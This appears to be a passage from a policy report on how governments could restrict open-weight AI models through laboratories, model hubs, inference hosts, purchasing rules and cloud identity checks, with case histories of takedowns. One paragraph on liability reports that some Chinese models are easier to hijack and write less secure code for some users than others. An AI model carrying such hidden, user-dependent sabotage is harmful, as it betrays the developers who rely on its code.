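The American and Chinese governments could each probably stop one of their own companies from publishing a particular model, because the company's managers have careers, property and families within reach of the state. Blocking a release would be simplest in China, where the draft would require a filing before every covered release. The United States would have to rely on a letter of doubtful legality, but Anthropic obeyed such a letter the same evening, and an open developer of similar size would have similar reasons to comply.

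Neither system lets the government recall weights, because both exclude technology that is already public. Both governments could punish a laboratory that published without permission, and China could order domestic websites to remove the file. But if Beijing refused to license Moonshot's next model, developers abroad could still download K3 and fine-tune it without China's permission.

A government's refusal also stops only its own laboratories. If Washington had blocked every American open release in June, GLM 5.2 would still have appeared. If China refused licences, American and European developers could still publish. The two governments could prevent far more releases by refusing the same kinds, because most laboratories able to train the largest models are in one country or the other. China's commerce ministry said in October that it favoured talks with other countries on the spread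 of AI technology. But the automatic licences show that Beijing wants open releases to continue, and Washington dropped its plans to restrict Chinese ones.

A laboratory that moves abroad to escape its home government may not succeed. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, moved to Singapore, and in December 2025 Meta agreed to buy it. After reviews by the commerce ministry and security officials, the Chinese authorities had the deal reversed. Registration now covers any change that puts Chinese technology under foreign control, and the final catalogue could require a licence for such a change. A company that moves would therefore still need permission to take its existing weights with it. Its engineers could, however, resign, join a laboratory in another country and train a new model under that country's rules.

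## Could model hubs enforce the rules instead?

A government that cannot make Moonshot apply for a licence might still be able to stop Hugging Face from carrying Moonshot's models. Most open-weight releases, American or Chinese, reach the public through a hub, and the largest hubs are companies with staff and bank accounts in the United States. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) lists eleven sites that let outsiders upload models as of November 2023. Nine were based in the United States, counting Hugging Face, which is also based in France. In comments to the US government, Hugging Face (2024) described itself as the most widely used platform for sharing machine learning systems.

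MacCarthy argues that the government could enforce a ban on models that fail a safety review through companies like Hugging Face and Amazon, because anyone who wanted a banned model would have to download it from a hosting platform or run it on rented servers, and American law reaches both. He overlooks torrents, but he fairly describes how most businesses get their models, and few of them would search a file-sharing network for a banned one.

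A model hub controls much less than a laboratory. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* ties each party's responsibility for an open release to what that party controls. By that principle, a hub can reasonably be held responsible for what it stores and who may download it, but not for how the developer trained the model or what people do with it after downloading it.

### How three hubs moderate

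Hugging Face had no content policy for models when it faced its first big controversy. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher further trained GPT-J, an open language model from EleutherAI, on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. He had the resulting model, GPT-4chan, post over 30,000 messages there and uploaded it to Hugging Face. Three days later the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticised the project but offered to leave the model up if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the features that let casual visitors try it. Staff could not find a way to restrict the model to researchers, so they blocked it completely.

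Since June 2023, Hugging Face has applied the same list of restricted content to models and comments. The list includes anything that violates an applicable copyright licence, so the company can end up enforcing any developer's private terms. In 2023 it removed a model that imitated Xi Jinping's singing voice because the licence for the software behind it forbade political use. Hugging Face later stated that the rights holder had asked for the removal, and Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether official pressure was behind the request. Chinese authorities had asked GitHub to remove similar voice models in 2021, and many of those remained available in Europe.

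GitHub, which Microsoft owns, mainly hosts program code, and its hardest cases concern tools with both good and bad uses. In October 2020 it removed youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos, after the American recording industry complained. It restored the program after apparently receiving legal advice that youtube-dl did not break any real copy protection, and set up a $1 million fund to help developers contest such complaints. In 2021 it angered security researchers by taking down code that exploited flaws in Microsoft's email server. Researchers routinely publish such code once a fix is available. After consulting them, GitHub adopted a policy that was narrower than its first draft and focused on attacks that use GitHub's own servers to deliver malware.

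GitHub has enforced even its strict rules unevenly. In 2019 it removed copies of DeepNude, an app that made fake nude pictures of women, but Gorwa and Veale still found several versions on the site in late 2023.

Civitai, a hub for image-generation models, started with almost no moderation and reportedly had fewer than ten employees in 2023. Under rules it adopted that year, software scanned uploaded images for sexual content, and a person checked new images made with any model marked as representing a real person or a minor. Uploaders marked their own models, so they could avoid the check by leaving a model unmarked. In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from its payment processors.

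### Why a model is harder to judge than a picture

A moderator can see everything in a picture at once, but can't tell what a model does by looking at its weights file. The moderator has to run the model, and each run produces only one of countless possible outputs.

Gorwa and Veale point out that a model can contain material that nobody has noticed. GPT-J, for example, memorised at least 1% of its training data, and the right prompt can make it reproduce some of that text. A model can also produce information that appears in no single training document, such as a profile of a private person assembled from scattered posts.

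Because a model is also a tool, a moderator could judge it by what the uploader intended, by misuse that has already happened, or by what it might be able to do. Intent is the easiest to assess, because the model's name and description often reveal it, but a careful uploader can hide it. Establishing misuse takes evidence from outside the hub. Establishing what a model might do takes expert testing, which a hub that receives thousands of uploads a day cannot do for each one.

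A state licence would take most of this work away from the hub, because the authority would judge whether a model was too dangerous and the hub would only have to check whether the authority had approved it. The hub would still have to work out whether an uploaded file was the approved model, a banned one or something made from either. It is well placed to answer that technical question because it has the file.

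### What European and American law already require

The EU's Digital Services Act applies to hosting services offered to people in the EU, including model hubs. A host is liable for illegal material its users store only if it knows about the material and fails to remove it quickly. Hosts must also let people report illegal material, give uploaders reasons for a removal and act on official orders. The Act rules out any general duty for hosts to monitor what they store.

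Under EU case law, which Gorwa and Veale summarise, a notice gives a company specific enough knowledge only if a diligent company could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal or factual examination. A complaint that a model could help somebody make a weapon would rarely meet that standard, because checking it requires scientific tests.

A licensing rule could make illegal weights much easier to recognise. The Act treats information as illegal if it breaches EU law or a member state's law. If a law forbade anyone to publish certain weights without approval, a complainant would only have to show that the weights lacked approval. Hubs would then probably have to remove them under the Act as it stands, even if the new law never mentioned hubs.

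The strictest duties in the EU's Digital Services Act, such as yearly risk assessments, apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. GitHub reported 11 to 12 million in 2023, and Hugging Face had not published a figure. User counts understate a hub's influence because most of its users are developers, whose products reach many more people. The AI Act does not fill this gap. Gorwa and Veale conclude that under it, a hub counts as neither a developer nor a user of the models it stores, although regulators could still order takedowns under the EU's product-safety rules.

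American law requires less of model hubs. Section 230 of the Communications Act protects websites from most liability for what their users post, with exceptions that include federal criminal law and intellectual property. A state therefore probably couldn't fine Hugging Face for hosting an unapproved model. Congress could still make hosting one a federal crime, or create a civil penalty that applies despite Section 230.

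Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a host avoids paying damages if it promptly removes a work when the copyright owner complains. If the uploader objects and the owner doesn't sue, the host puts the work back. A licensing authority could not use this procedure, because the complaint must come from the copyright owner or an agent, and weights may not have a copyright owner. Uploaders must also identify themselves to object, which Gorwa and Veale think may discourage anonymous developers from contesting a removal.

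The law firm Steptoe's (2026) selective list of federal AI legislation, updated in August, contained only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. The act requires platforms to remove sexual images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. It covers the images, not the models that produce them. As far as is publicly known, no federal law requires a hub to check a model before publishing it, verify uploaders or search for copies of a model it has removed.

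### Four duties a law could add

If an authority bans a model as large as Kimi K3 after its developer has posted it, other users will already have uploaded exact copies, quantized versions, fine-tuned versions and adapters.

Under a notice-and-takedown rule, the authority would report each page and the hub would remove it. This works for the developer's own page, but each re-upload needs another notice, and posting a copy under a new account takes little effort. In 2019, however, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a defamation case against Facebook that a court may order a host to remove posts identical or equivalent to one already found illegal, as long as the host does not have to assess each one afresh. Such an order would cover exact copies of the weights, but it might not cover fine-tuned versions, because the hub would have to investigate where they came from and most uploaders do not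 record a parent model.

The rule would also have to cover private storage. In April 2024 Civitai introduced Vault, which lets members keep a copy of a model after the site deletes its public page.

A law could instead make hubs check for a state licence before publishing a model. Checking every model by hand would be expensive. Hugging Face had about 300,000 model repositories in August 2023 and 2.9 million in July 2026, so it gained roughly 2,400 a day. At half an hour each, reviewing the new ones would take about 150 people working eight hours every day.

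The hub would need an automatic way to identify the few uploads that required approval. Its software can usually count the parameters in a file, so it could apply a size threshold like the two trillion parameters in China's draft catalogue. It could not apply a compute threshold, because the file does not show how much computation went into training. The hub would refuse to publish a model above the size threshold unless the uploader supplied an approval number that matched the authority's register.

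This check would catch exact copies under any name, as well as quantized and most fine-tuned versions, since they have as many weights as the original. It would miss adapters, smaller models distilled from the banned one, and copies split across several repositories. The authority would also have to decide whether derivative models could use the original's approval number. If they could, someone could remove an approved model's safeguards and publish the result under the same number.

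Matching file hashes would be the easiest duty for model hubs to carry out. Hugging Face already records a SHA-256 hash for each large file, so it could check new uploads against the hashes of banned files with very little extra computation. But developers normally split a very large model into many files, and anyone who splits it at different points changes the hashes without changing the weights.

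The hub could compare the weights with a tool like the one that Bin Adil and Aamir built. That would catch quantized copies and probably many fine-tuned ones. There is little evidence on how often the tool wrongly matches models, because only two of the fifteen models in their test had no parent to find. At 2,400 uploads a day, even one wrong match in a thousand would wrongly block two or three models daily. The comparison would miss adapters, because they contain none of the original weights. However, an adapter is useless without the original model, so its files or description usually name that model, and the hub could search for the name.

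Finally, a law could require hubs to verify who their uploaders are. The Digital Services Act already requires online marketplaces to collect a trader's name, address and identification before letting them sell to consumers in the EU. Some model developers make downloaders give contact details through Hugging Face, but Gorwa and Veale report that hubs do not check these details and suggest that the step may be little more than "friction theatre".

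A real identity check would save investigators from having to track down anonymous uploaders and would deter people who expect to be punished. The hub would still know nothing more about the file itself, and a student with a verified account could unknowingly upload a derivative of a banned model. Some researchers also have good reasons to post anonymously, for example when a conference reviews papers without knowing the authors' names.

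A Just Security essay about export controls argues that know-your-customer checks would destroy the core of open access. That is a strong objection to checking everyone who downloads a model, but a rule that applied only to uploaders would leave downloading as open as before.

The size check and the weight comparison are the most useful of the four duties against re-uploads and derivatives. Both rely on things the hub can measure, so they work even if the uploader lies.

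### The TikTok statute as a template

Congress has already made distributors enforce a ban on foreign software. In March 2024 the House passed the *Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act*, which names TikTok and its Chinese owner, ByteDance. AGORA's *21st Century Peace through Strength Act, Division D* (2024) summarises a version from the following month, which prohibited companies from distributing, maintaining or updating apps controlled by foreign adversaries in the United States, with civil penalties and an exemption if the owner sold the app. The version that became law in April 2024 kept this design.

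The statute applies to app stores and companies that host TikTok, not to people who have or use the app. These companies face penalties of up to $5,000 for each American user who obtained or updated the app through them. Apple and Google removed TikTok from their stores when the ban took effect in January 2025 and restored it in February, after President Trump had ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law.

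The same design would give a government strong leverage over a hub. If 100,000 Americans downloaded a banned model from Hugging Face, the penalty could reach $500 million, and the government would not have to identify or prosecute any of the downloaders. But the statute covers only users in the United States, so a hub could comply by refusing downloads from American internet addresses. An American who disguised their address could still get the file. Copies already downloaded would also keep working, whereas TikTok depends on its servers.

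The existing statute does not cover model weights. Apart from ByteDance's own apps, it applies only to apps and websites that let account holders share content with one another, have more than a million monthly users, and are controlled by a foreign adversary. The newsletter writer pamannai asked in *Can Deepseek Be Banned in the U.S* whether the law could apply to DeepSeek's models, but these definitions exclude the weights.

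No member of Congress appears to have introduced a bill extending this template to weights. Senator Hawley's 2025 bill targets importers. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, citing the New York Times, reported in summer 2026 that the White House preferred bans on specific Chinese models. A list of named models would be easier for hubs to apply than a general category such as "Chinese AI". According to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026), the American response by October consisted of technical defences against distillation, procurement bans and support for domestic competitors. None of these measures puts a duty on hubs.

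### Nvidia buys the largest hub

On September 3, 2026, Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to leave it open, The Next Web reported. Nvidia had invested in a 2023 funding round that valued Hugging Face at about $4.5 billion.

Nvidia can afford reviewers and engineers that a smaller company would struggle to pay for. It also needs the US government's permission to sell some of its chips abroad, so it has a strong reason to cooperate with officials. An official who wanted a model removed might only have to ask, and the uploader would have no formal order to challenge in court.

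But Nvidia also benefits when more people run open models, because many of them buy or rent its chips. It publishes open-weight models too, so under a licensing rule, the owner of the largest hub would be checking its competitors' approvals and could delay their releases while its own went through.

Nvidia and Microsoft, the owners of Hugging Face and GitHub, oppose restrictions. Both signed an industry letter on July 24, 2026, which the Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* quotes as calling openness possibly "one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". Hugging Face also argues that open models can outperform commercial ones in cyber defence, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. Its use of GLM 5.2 after the July break-in is some evidence for that. These are good arguments against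 banning open models in general, but they are weaker against removing a particular model that has failed a safety test.

A better objection to regulating hubs is that they may remove too much. If a hub faces a large penalty for leaving a file online and none for deleting it, its safest course is to delete anything doubtful. GitHub first responded to the youtube-dl complaint by removing the project, which shows that this can happen even at a company with Microsoft's resources.

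Gorwa and Veale suggest that hubs publish a standard form for the evidence a complainant must supply, and that others help pay for the expertise to assess it. They also want better ways to appeal. A licensing law could reduce the risk further by protecting any hub that relied in good faith on the authority's register.

Compliance would be harder for small hubs, as it would be for small developers. Some hubs might close or stop accepting large models, which would give Hugging Face an even larger share of the market. A regulator would then have fewer companies to supervise, but a mistaken removal by Hugging Face would affect more people.

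### ModelScope and other hubs abroad

The best-known Chinese hub is ModelScope, which Alibaba launched in 2022. It has had little competition from Hugging Face in mainland China, where people have generally needed software that bypasses the country's internet controls to open Hugging Face's site since 2023. Chinese laboratories often publish the same weights on both hubs. If an American order made Hugging Face delete one of these models, a student in Ohio could still download it from ModelScope.

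Alibaba also makes the Qwen models, which have passed one billion downloads and form the base of roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. A ban that covered Qwen would therefore give many developers a reason to move to ModelScope, where they could find the original models and post their own versions.

Alibaba has investors and customers in the United States, so US officials could pressure it in ways that would not work against a small foreign site. The Digital Services Act formally covers ModelScope if it offers its service in the EU, and would require it to appoint a legal representative there. But collecting a fine could be as hard as it has been with Clearview.

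European hubs would further complicate a US ban. The Atlantic Council asks how a ban would treat an American startup's improved version of a Chinese model if someone later hosted it in Europe. Under a statute like the TikTok one, the European host would break the law only by serving users in the United States, and American authorities would have little power over a host with no US business.

Governments may be unable to identify who operates some hubs. Gorwa and Veale describe Shoggoth, a hub that appeared in 2023 and used peer-to-peer technology specifically to resist moderation. They could not determine which country it belonged to.

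MacCarthy accepts that offshore facilities are the real obstacle to enforcing a ban, and he proposes cooperating with China on a narrow set of shared dangers, such as biological weapons. Beijing could easily require ModelScope to check that a laboratory had registered its release or obtained an export licence. But ModelScope would then be enforcing China's decisions and would have no reason to remove a model that Washington had banned but Beijing had licensed.

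## Could rules reach the companies that run the models?

A student in Ohio can download Kimi K3 from ModelScope, but their computer almost certainly cannot run it. Most people who want to use a model that large pay an inference host to run it. Hosts have data centres, contracts and bank accounts, so a regulator can reach them even after the weights have spread. But a rule for hosts affects only people who lack the hardware to run the model themselves.

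### How much memory a model needs

A computer runs a model at a useful speed only if the weights fit in fast memory. The amount is easy to work out:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

At 4 bits per weight, a model with 2.8 trillion weights needs 1.4 terabytes of memory. Many data-centre accelerators (processors built for AI work) have 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone would need 18 of them. A model with 27 billion weights needs 13.5 gigabytes at the same precision and fits on one consumer graphics card.

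K3 needs slightly more than this estimate. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the description published with the weights, gives the format as MXFP4, which stores each weight in 4 bits and adds an 8-bit scaling factor for every group of 32 weights, for an average of 4.25 bits per weight. Unsloth's *Kimi K3*, a guide from a company that makes compressed models, adds that Moonshot kept a minority of the weights at 16 bits. The download is therefore 1.56 terabytes, as Willison (2026) noted in *27th July 2026* on the day of release, and holding it takes 20 accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

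K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights for each token, but even a single user needs enough memory for the whole model. Most of the weights are in groups called "experts". The model uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token and may use different ones for the next, so all of them have to be in memory. This design reduces computation, which helps a host serve many customers at once.

One user reported on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page that they ran K3 on 16 accelerators with 141 gigabytes of memory each and got 16.8 tokens per second for a single request, or 147 per second across 54 simultaneous requests. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3*, a set of instructions for businesses, uses 32 accelerators of the same type or 16 newer ones. According to the cloud company Hyperstack, Moonshot recommends at least 64, because the model runs more efficiently when many chips share a fast connection.

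If each chip rents for $2.50 an hour, sixteen cost $960 a day, and one person using K3 without pause would get about 1.45 million tokens from them. According to Willison, most hosts charged $15 per million output tokens on the day of release, so the same output would have cost about $22. Even with 54 requests running all day, the rented chips would produce only about $190 worth of output. Hosts also charge for input, and larger installations are more efficient, but very few users would save money by running K3 themselves.

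### Compression and smaller models

Developers often publish weights at 16 bits, and users can usually cut them to 4 bits with little loss of quality. Moonshot has already made that reduction for K3, which it trained in the later stages to work at 4 bits. Compressing the model below 4 bits damages it more.

Unsloth's smallest version of K3 takes up 594 gigabytes, an average of 1.7 bits per weight, and would fit on eight 80-gigabyte accelerators. Its first choice for the next token matches the original's about 79% of the time. An 861-gigabyte version matches about 90% of the time and needs eleven accelerators. Some mismatches are harmless because two words can often serve equally well, but small errors can add up over a long task.

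Someone has also made K3 small enough for one desktop computer. *Kimi-K3-REAP640-IQ1_S-GGUF* starts from Unsloth's smallest version and deletes 256 of the 896 experts, chosen because English and programming rarely use them. It is 441 gigabytes and runs on a Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes of memory, which cost about $10,000 when Apple introduced it in 2025. The model's maker reports that it can complete real programming tasks but has lost much of its ability in Chinese and Japanese. A wealthy hobbyist can therefore run a worse version of K3 without a hosting company.

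Progress in small models weakens a rule for hosts more than compression does. The research group Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single gaming graphics card could run models as good as the best ones from a year earlier or less. The estimate rests on benchmarks, which may overstate the abilities of small models, and the lag behind the best models could be longer for the long programming tasks at which K3 is strong. Even so, a rule for hosts would control a given capability only until a model that fits on a home computer has it too.

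### Who depends on hosts

Inference hosts range from Amazon and Microsoft to specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. They can all offer the same public weights, so they compete on price, which is a large part of the appeal of Chinese models.

The best-known usage figures come from OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to AI models. On November 20, 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese AI. Citing it, Uren (2026) writes that 60% of the tokens that Americans requested through OpenRouter in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Rogin and Frankel, in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*,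 give a similar figure for Chinese models alone, which they say accounted for close to 60% of all tokens on the service, nearly three times their share in January.

The chairmen warn that such data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models, because OpenRouter has no data on what companies run on their own servers. The data could also overstate it, because developers who use a router are often looking for the cheapest model, and OpenRouter doesn't count the purchases many large companies make directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. The figures show that Chinese open-weight models are popular with developers who use OpenRouter, but they don't measure those models' share of the whole American market.

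The investigation also covered three companies in detail. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer support, Anysphere built its coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and DoorDash has approved several families of Chinese models. Uren reports that all three chose models by cost, speed, performance and flexibility. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, but the chairmen did not calculate the cost of running an open-weight model privately. The rental figures above suggest that a company running a model as large as K3 without a host would lose much of the price advantage.

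### Making hosts liable

One of the four measures the administration considered and dropped in 2025 was an order on companies that host AI models. According to Axios, it would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach.

Requiring hosts to guarantee that Chinese models were secure would have worked much like a ban. A host can check its own servers, but nobody can prove that a model with trillions of weights has no hidden behaviour. Large hosts would probably have dropped Chinese models to avoid an open-ended risk. A small host with few assets might have kept offering them, since it could go bankrupt if it lost a large claim. Requiring insurance as well would have closed this loophole.

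The case for liability is weaker for data theft than for a model's behaviour. An American host that runs Qwen on its own machines sends nothing to Alibaba. But the Manhattan Institute reports that independent testers found Chinese models much easier to hijack than American ones, and that several write less secure code for some users than for others. Those faults are in the weights, so they remain wherever a company runs the model. According to Yeni Şafak, Garbarino and Moolenaar did not establish that the three companies' use of Chinese models had led to a cyberattack or a leak.

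A president cannot normally create a new right to sue by executive order, so the liability would have needed some other legal basis, such as the Commerce Department's power over technology from foreign adversaries. Moonshot has made that power easier to use, because K3's copyright licence requires a separate agreement from companies that earn above a certain amount, and almost every commercial host of K3 does. The newsletter Interconnected points out that the government would almost certainly win an argument that such a contract is a transaction, whereas downloading a file might count as an exempt transfer of information. This argument does not apply to a company that runs K3 only for its own staff, because it needs no contract.

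The advantage depends on the developer's choice of terms. A host can sell access to GLM 5.2, which has an MIT licence, without contacting its developer, Z.ai. If Washington used Moonshot's contracts against the company, Chinese laboratories would have a reason to return to licences without such conditions.

Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, opposes bans on open models but reaches a similar legal conclusion. He argues that restrictions on services and transactions have the best chance of surviving in court, and that companies providing access to a model can often prevent misuse most cheaply because they see the accounts, payments and pattern of requests. His main example is a laboratory that sells access to its own closed model. The argument is weaker for open weights, because a customer turned away by one host can go to another or rent chips directly.

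A state licence for models would avoid some of the problems with liability, because a host, like a hub, would only have to check for an approval number. Inspectors could read the host's public price list and buy a few requests to check that the list is accurate. They would also need access to the servers, because a host could sell a banned model under another name.

### Bans on business use

A government could go further and forbid companies to use certain models, whether on a host's servers or their own. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, has argued that a ban on corporate use would have real effects even though it would not stop downloads. A large company cannot easily hide what its products run on, because it has auditors, lawyers and former employees, and its business customers often ask what technology it uses. DoorDash's co-founder said openly that the company sends some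 internal tasks to Kimi.

The ban would be hardest to apply to derivative models such as Anysphere's. Garbarino and Moolenaar recommend standards for identifying a model's origin and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and components inside a product. Such a list would help honest companies comply, but it depends on each supplier knowing and reporting what it built on. A company that had distilled Kimi into a new model could leave Kimi off the list.

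Companies may also abandon Chinese models without a ban. One of Axios's sources described the process as "slower and more durable", and pointed to purchasing rules, threats of blacklisting and public pressure. These pressures could end much business use without any decision a court could review. They would also hurt companies that had checked their models carefully. DoorDash told the investigators that it treats a model's output as untrusted and uses cryptographic hashes to check that nobody has altered the files.

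### Government purchasing

The government has the clearest legal power over its own purchases. It can refuse to buy a product without declaring an emergency or proving that weights are goods. In August, a policy consultant told Axios that restricting Chinese models was a fight over access and purchasing that officials were still negotiating separately from the White House's review framework.

A Department of Homeland Security order excludes DeepSeek from the systems of federal civilian agencies. Other Chinese developers face fewer restrictions. Reuters later reported in Hindustan Times that in September 2026 it had found a US government website using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations. By then the FBI had accused the model's developer of copying Anthropic's technology.

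Garbarino and Moolenaar made twelve recommendations. Besides the bans in federal systems and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, they want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and stop recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from spending the money on them. The infrastructure ban and the grant rule would affect companies and local governments that do not sell to the federal government.

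The reach of a purchasing ban depends on what it requires of contractors. In 2018 Congress passed a strict ban aimed at the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. Since August 2020, federal agencies generally may not contract with a company that uses Huawei equipment as a substantial or essential part of any system, even one unrelated to its government work. A similar rule for AI would force companies such as Amazon and Microsoft to choose between federal contracts and hosting Chinese models. The chairmen's recommendation appears to cover only the contract work, so a contractor could keep using Qwen for its other customers.

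Uren thinks the chairmen are vague about the security risks. They warn that ordinary tests may miss problems in Chinese models, and he replies that this is true of any AI system. He prefers their proposal for a national programme to build better American open-weight models, with public computing resources and federal agencies as customers. If it succeeded, companies would have less reason to evade a ban. But American open-weight models would be just as hard to withdraw as Chinese ones, so the programme would address dependence on China and do little to help a regulator worried about dangerous capabilities.

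Both chairmen lose their posts in January, when Democrats take control of the House. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the select committee, told Rogin and Frankel that the United States has to lead on open-source AI, or China could become "the world's AI producer".

### The disclosure plan

The disclosure rule officials were considering in November is milder. According to Reuters, the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies post the information on their websites. Three people told Reuters the aim was to discourage such use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the plan had much support or would become a formal rule.

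Disclosure would put most pressure on companies that sell to the public. They might respond as Airbnb did when it told Reuters that its AI runs "overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models" and that it uses a few Chinese ones only through approved American providers. A customer reading that on a website might not object. A software company without a famous brand would face even less pressure.

The rule would still help to enforce a later ban, because it would produce a list of companies that use Chinese models. It would also create an offence that is easier to prove than harm from a model, since an investigator would only need to show that the company used Qwen and did not disclose it. Companies that don't know which models their suppliers built on would be a problem here too. Moolenaar welcomed the plan as a way to manage risks that he thinks remain even when a company runs a Chinese model on its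 own machines.

### Identity checks for cloud customers

Anyone can avoid an inference host by renting chips from a cloud company and installing the weights themselves. A government could trace these users by making cloud companies check their customers' identities.

The US government has pursued this idea since January 2021, when President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write identity rules for foreign customers of American cloud companies. He was worried about foreign hackers who rented American servers to disguise their attacks. In January 2024, under President Biden, Commerce proposed a rule that would have required cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities and collect their names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

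Trump revoked Biden's order on AI in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reporting part of the proposed rule but left his own 2021 order in place. Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule by December 2026. Its November rule on remote access to chips requires identity checks only at certain overseas data centres.

Neither measure would help much against someone who rents chips to run an open-weight model. The 2024 proposal covered only foreign customers, so an American could have rented 16 accelerators for K3 without any check. A rule for open weights would have to cover Americans too, and set a minimum rental size to spare ordinary customers. A minimum of eight high-end accelerators would include anyone who runs K3 as Moonshot published it. But someone who runs a 27-billion-weight model needs only one, as do a very large number of students and small businesses.

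Even if a cloud company knows a customer's name, it may not know what the customer is running, and hospitals and banks rely on it not to look. Identity records would mainly help investigators find out, after a crime, who had rented the servers involved.

### Which uses a rule could end

| Use | Rule that would reach it | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| A large model through an American host | Approval requirement for hosts | Could end almost all of it |
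| Any model in a federal agency | Purchasing ban | Could end it where the agency knows the model's origin |
| Any model on a company's own servers | Ban on business use | Could end most open use, but not hidden use or unrecognised derivatives |
| A large model on rented chips | Identity checks | Would make users easier to trace |
| A large model through a foreign host | Ban on business use; sanctions on the host | Could stop most companies, but few individuals |
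| A small model on a home computer | None of these rules | No effect |

A ban on American hosts would have limited effect because developers could use foreign ones. A developer in Ohio could send requests for K3 to a company in Singapore, or to Moonshot itself, and would notice little difference except a short delay. The government could order American routers such as OpenRouter to drop those hosts, and banks could refuse the payments. Most companies with customer data to protect would then stop using foreign hosts, but someone with a foreign account and a means of paying could continue.

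The ban would mainly raise the price of misusing a model. At the rates above, a week of constant use of K3 costs about $150 through a host and about $6,700 on rented chips. The higher price and the skill needed to set up the chips would probably deter casual offenders, but a criminal group that earns money from cyberattacks could pay it. Someone using the 27-billion-weight model at home would pay only for the computer and the electricity, with or without the ban.

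## What happens to a model after it is taken down?

Someone who runs a small model at home needs only the file, so a rule to stop them has to make the file hard to get. Developers and hubs have tried to withdraw published weights several times since 2022, and established sources confirm four of the attempts. A private company made the decision each time, and no government had made it a crime to keep or share the file.

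| Model | Who acted, and on what basis | Copies afterwards | Evidence on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan, 2022 | Hugging Face, through control of its own site | No reliable record | None |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Meta, with copyright notices | Torrents were already circulating; GitHub restored a removed repository | No counts, but research based on the model continued |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2024 | Runway, by deleting its own page | On the same hub within nine days | Over two million downloads of one copy, with no earlier figure to compare |
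| Models of real people, 2025 | Civitai, under pressure from payment companies | More than 5,000 on Hugging Face within eight weeks | No counts after the ban |

The GPT-4chan case adds little, because nobody seems to have tracked the copies that people made before Hugging Face blocked the model.

### Meta's notices over LLaMA

LLaMA's weights leaked in early March 2023, when somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. CyberScoop soon found the model easily available through various torrents. One person proposed adding a torrent link to a page that Meta's researchers kept on GitHub.

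Meta responded with copyright complaints. In the Hugging Face thread *Legal issue(s)*, a staff member posting as osanseviero announced that Meta had asked for a page to be removed and invited both sides to comment publicly. Another user replied that the link to a discussion of a different LLaMA page was dead, so that page was probably already gone. Vice reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, warned users against uploading the weights.

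The largest removal happened on GitHub. In a notice dated March 20, Meta (2023) named one repository, llama-dl, which helped people download LLaMA. Hundreds of users had made linked copies of it, known as forks. The firm that sent the notice for Meta said that all or most of the forks infringed too, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. GitHub could do this because it records forks automatically, whereas most models on Hugging Face have no documented parent model.

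GitHub restored the material after the affected user objected that copyright did not protect it, according to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*. Meta does not appear to have taken the dispute further. Suing would have been risky, because a court might have ruled that copyright does not cover weights at all. A licensing authority would not face that risk because it would rely on its own statute, and an uploader could not defeat its case by disputing who owned the weights.

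The notices did not affect the torrents. In a letter of June 6, 2023, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal asked Meta what it had done to prevent abuse of the model and complained that anyone in the world could get it "without monitoring or oversight" (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023).

Nobody published counts of LLaMA's users before and after the notices, so it is unclear whether use fell, but research continued. About ten days after the GitHub notice, a group from several American universities announced Vicuna, a chatbot fine-tuned from LLaMA. To respect Meta's terms, the group at first published only the differences between its weights and Meta's, which were useless without a copy of LLaMA. So the terms still influenced what university researchers published, even though LLaMA's weights were easy to find.

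In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download. After that, few people had a reason to look for the leaked model, so its later use cannot show whether the takedown notices would eventually have worked.

### Runway's withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

The AI company Runway created the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 with funding from Stability AI, according to IEEE Spectrum. When the model was released in 2022, Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take it down as a leak of its intellectual property. Hugging Face flagged the page while it waited for a formal legal request, then closed the matter when Stability's lawyers withdrew the complaint, according to Hugging Face's *Legal issue(s)*.

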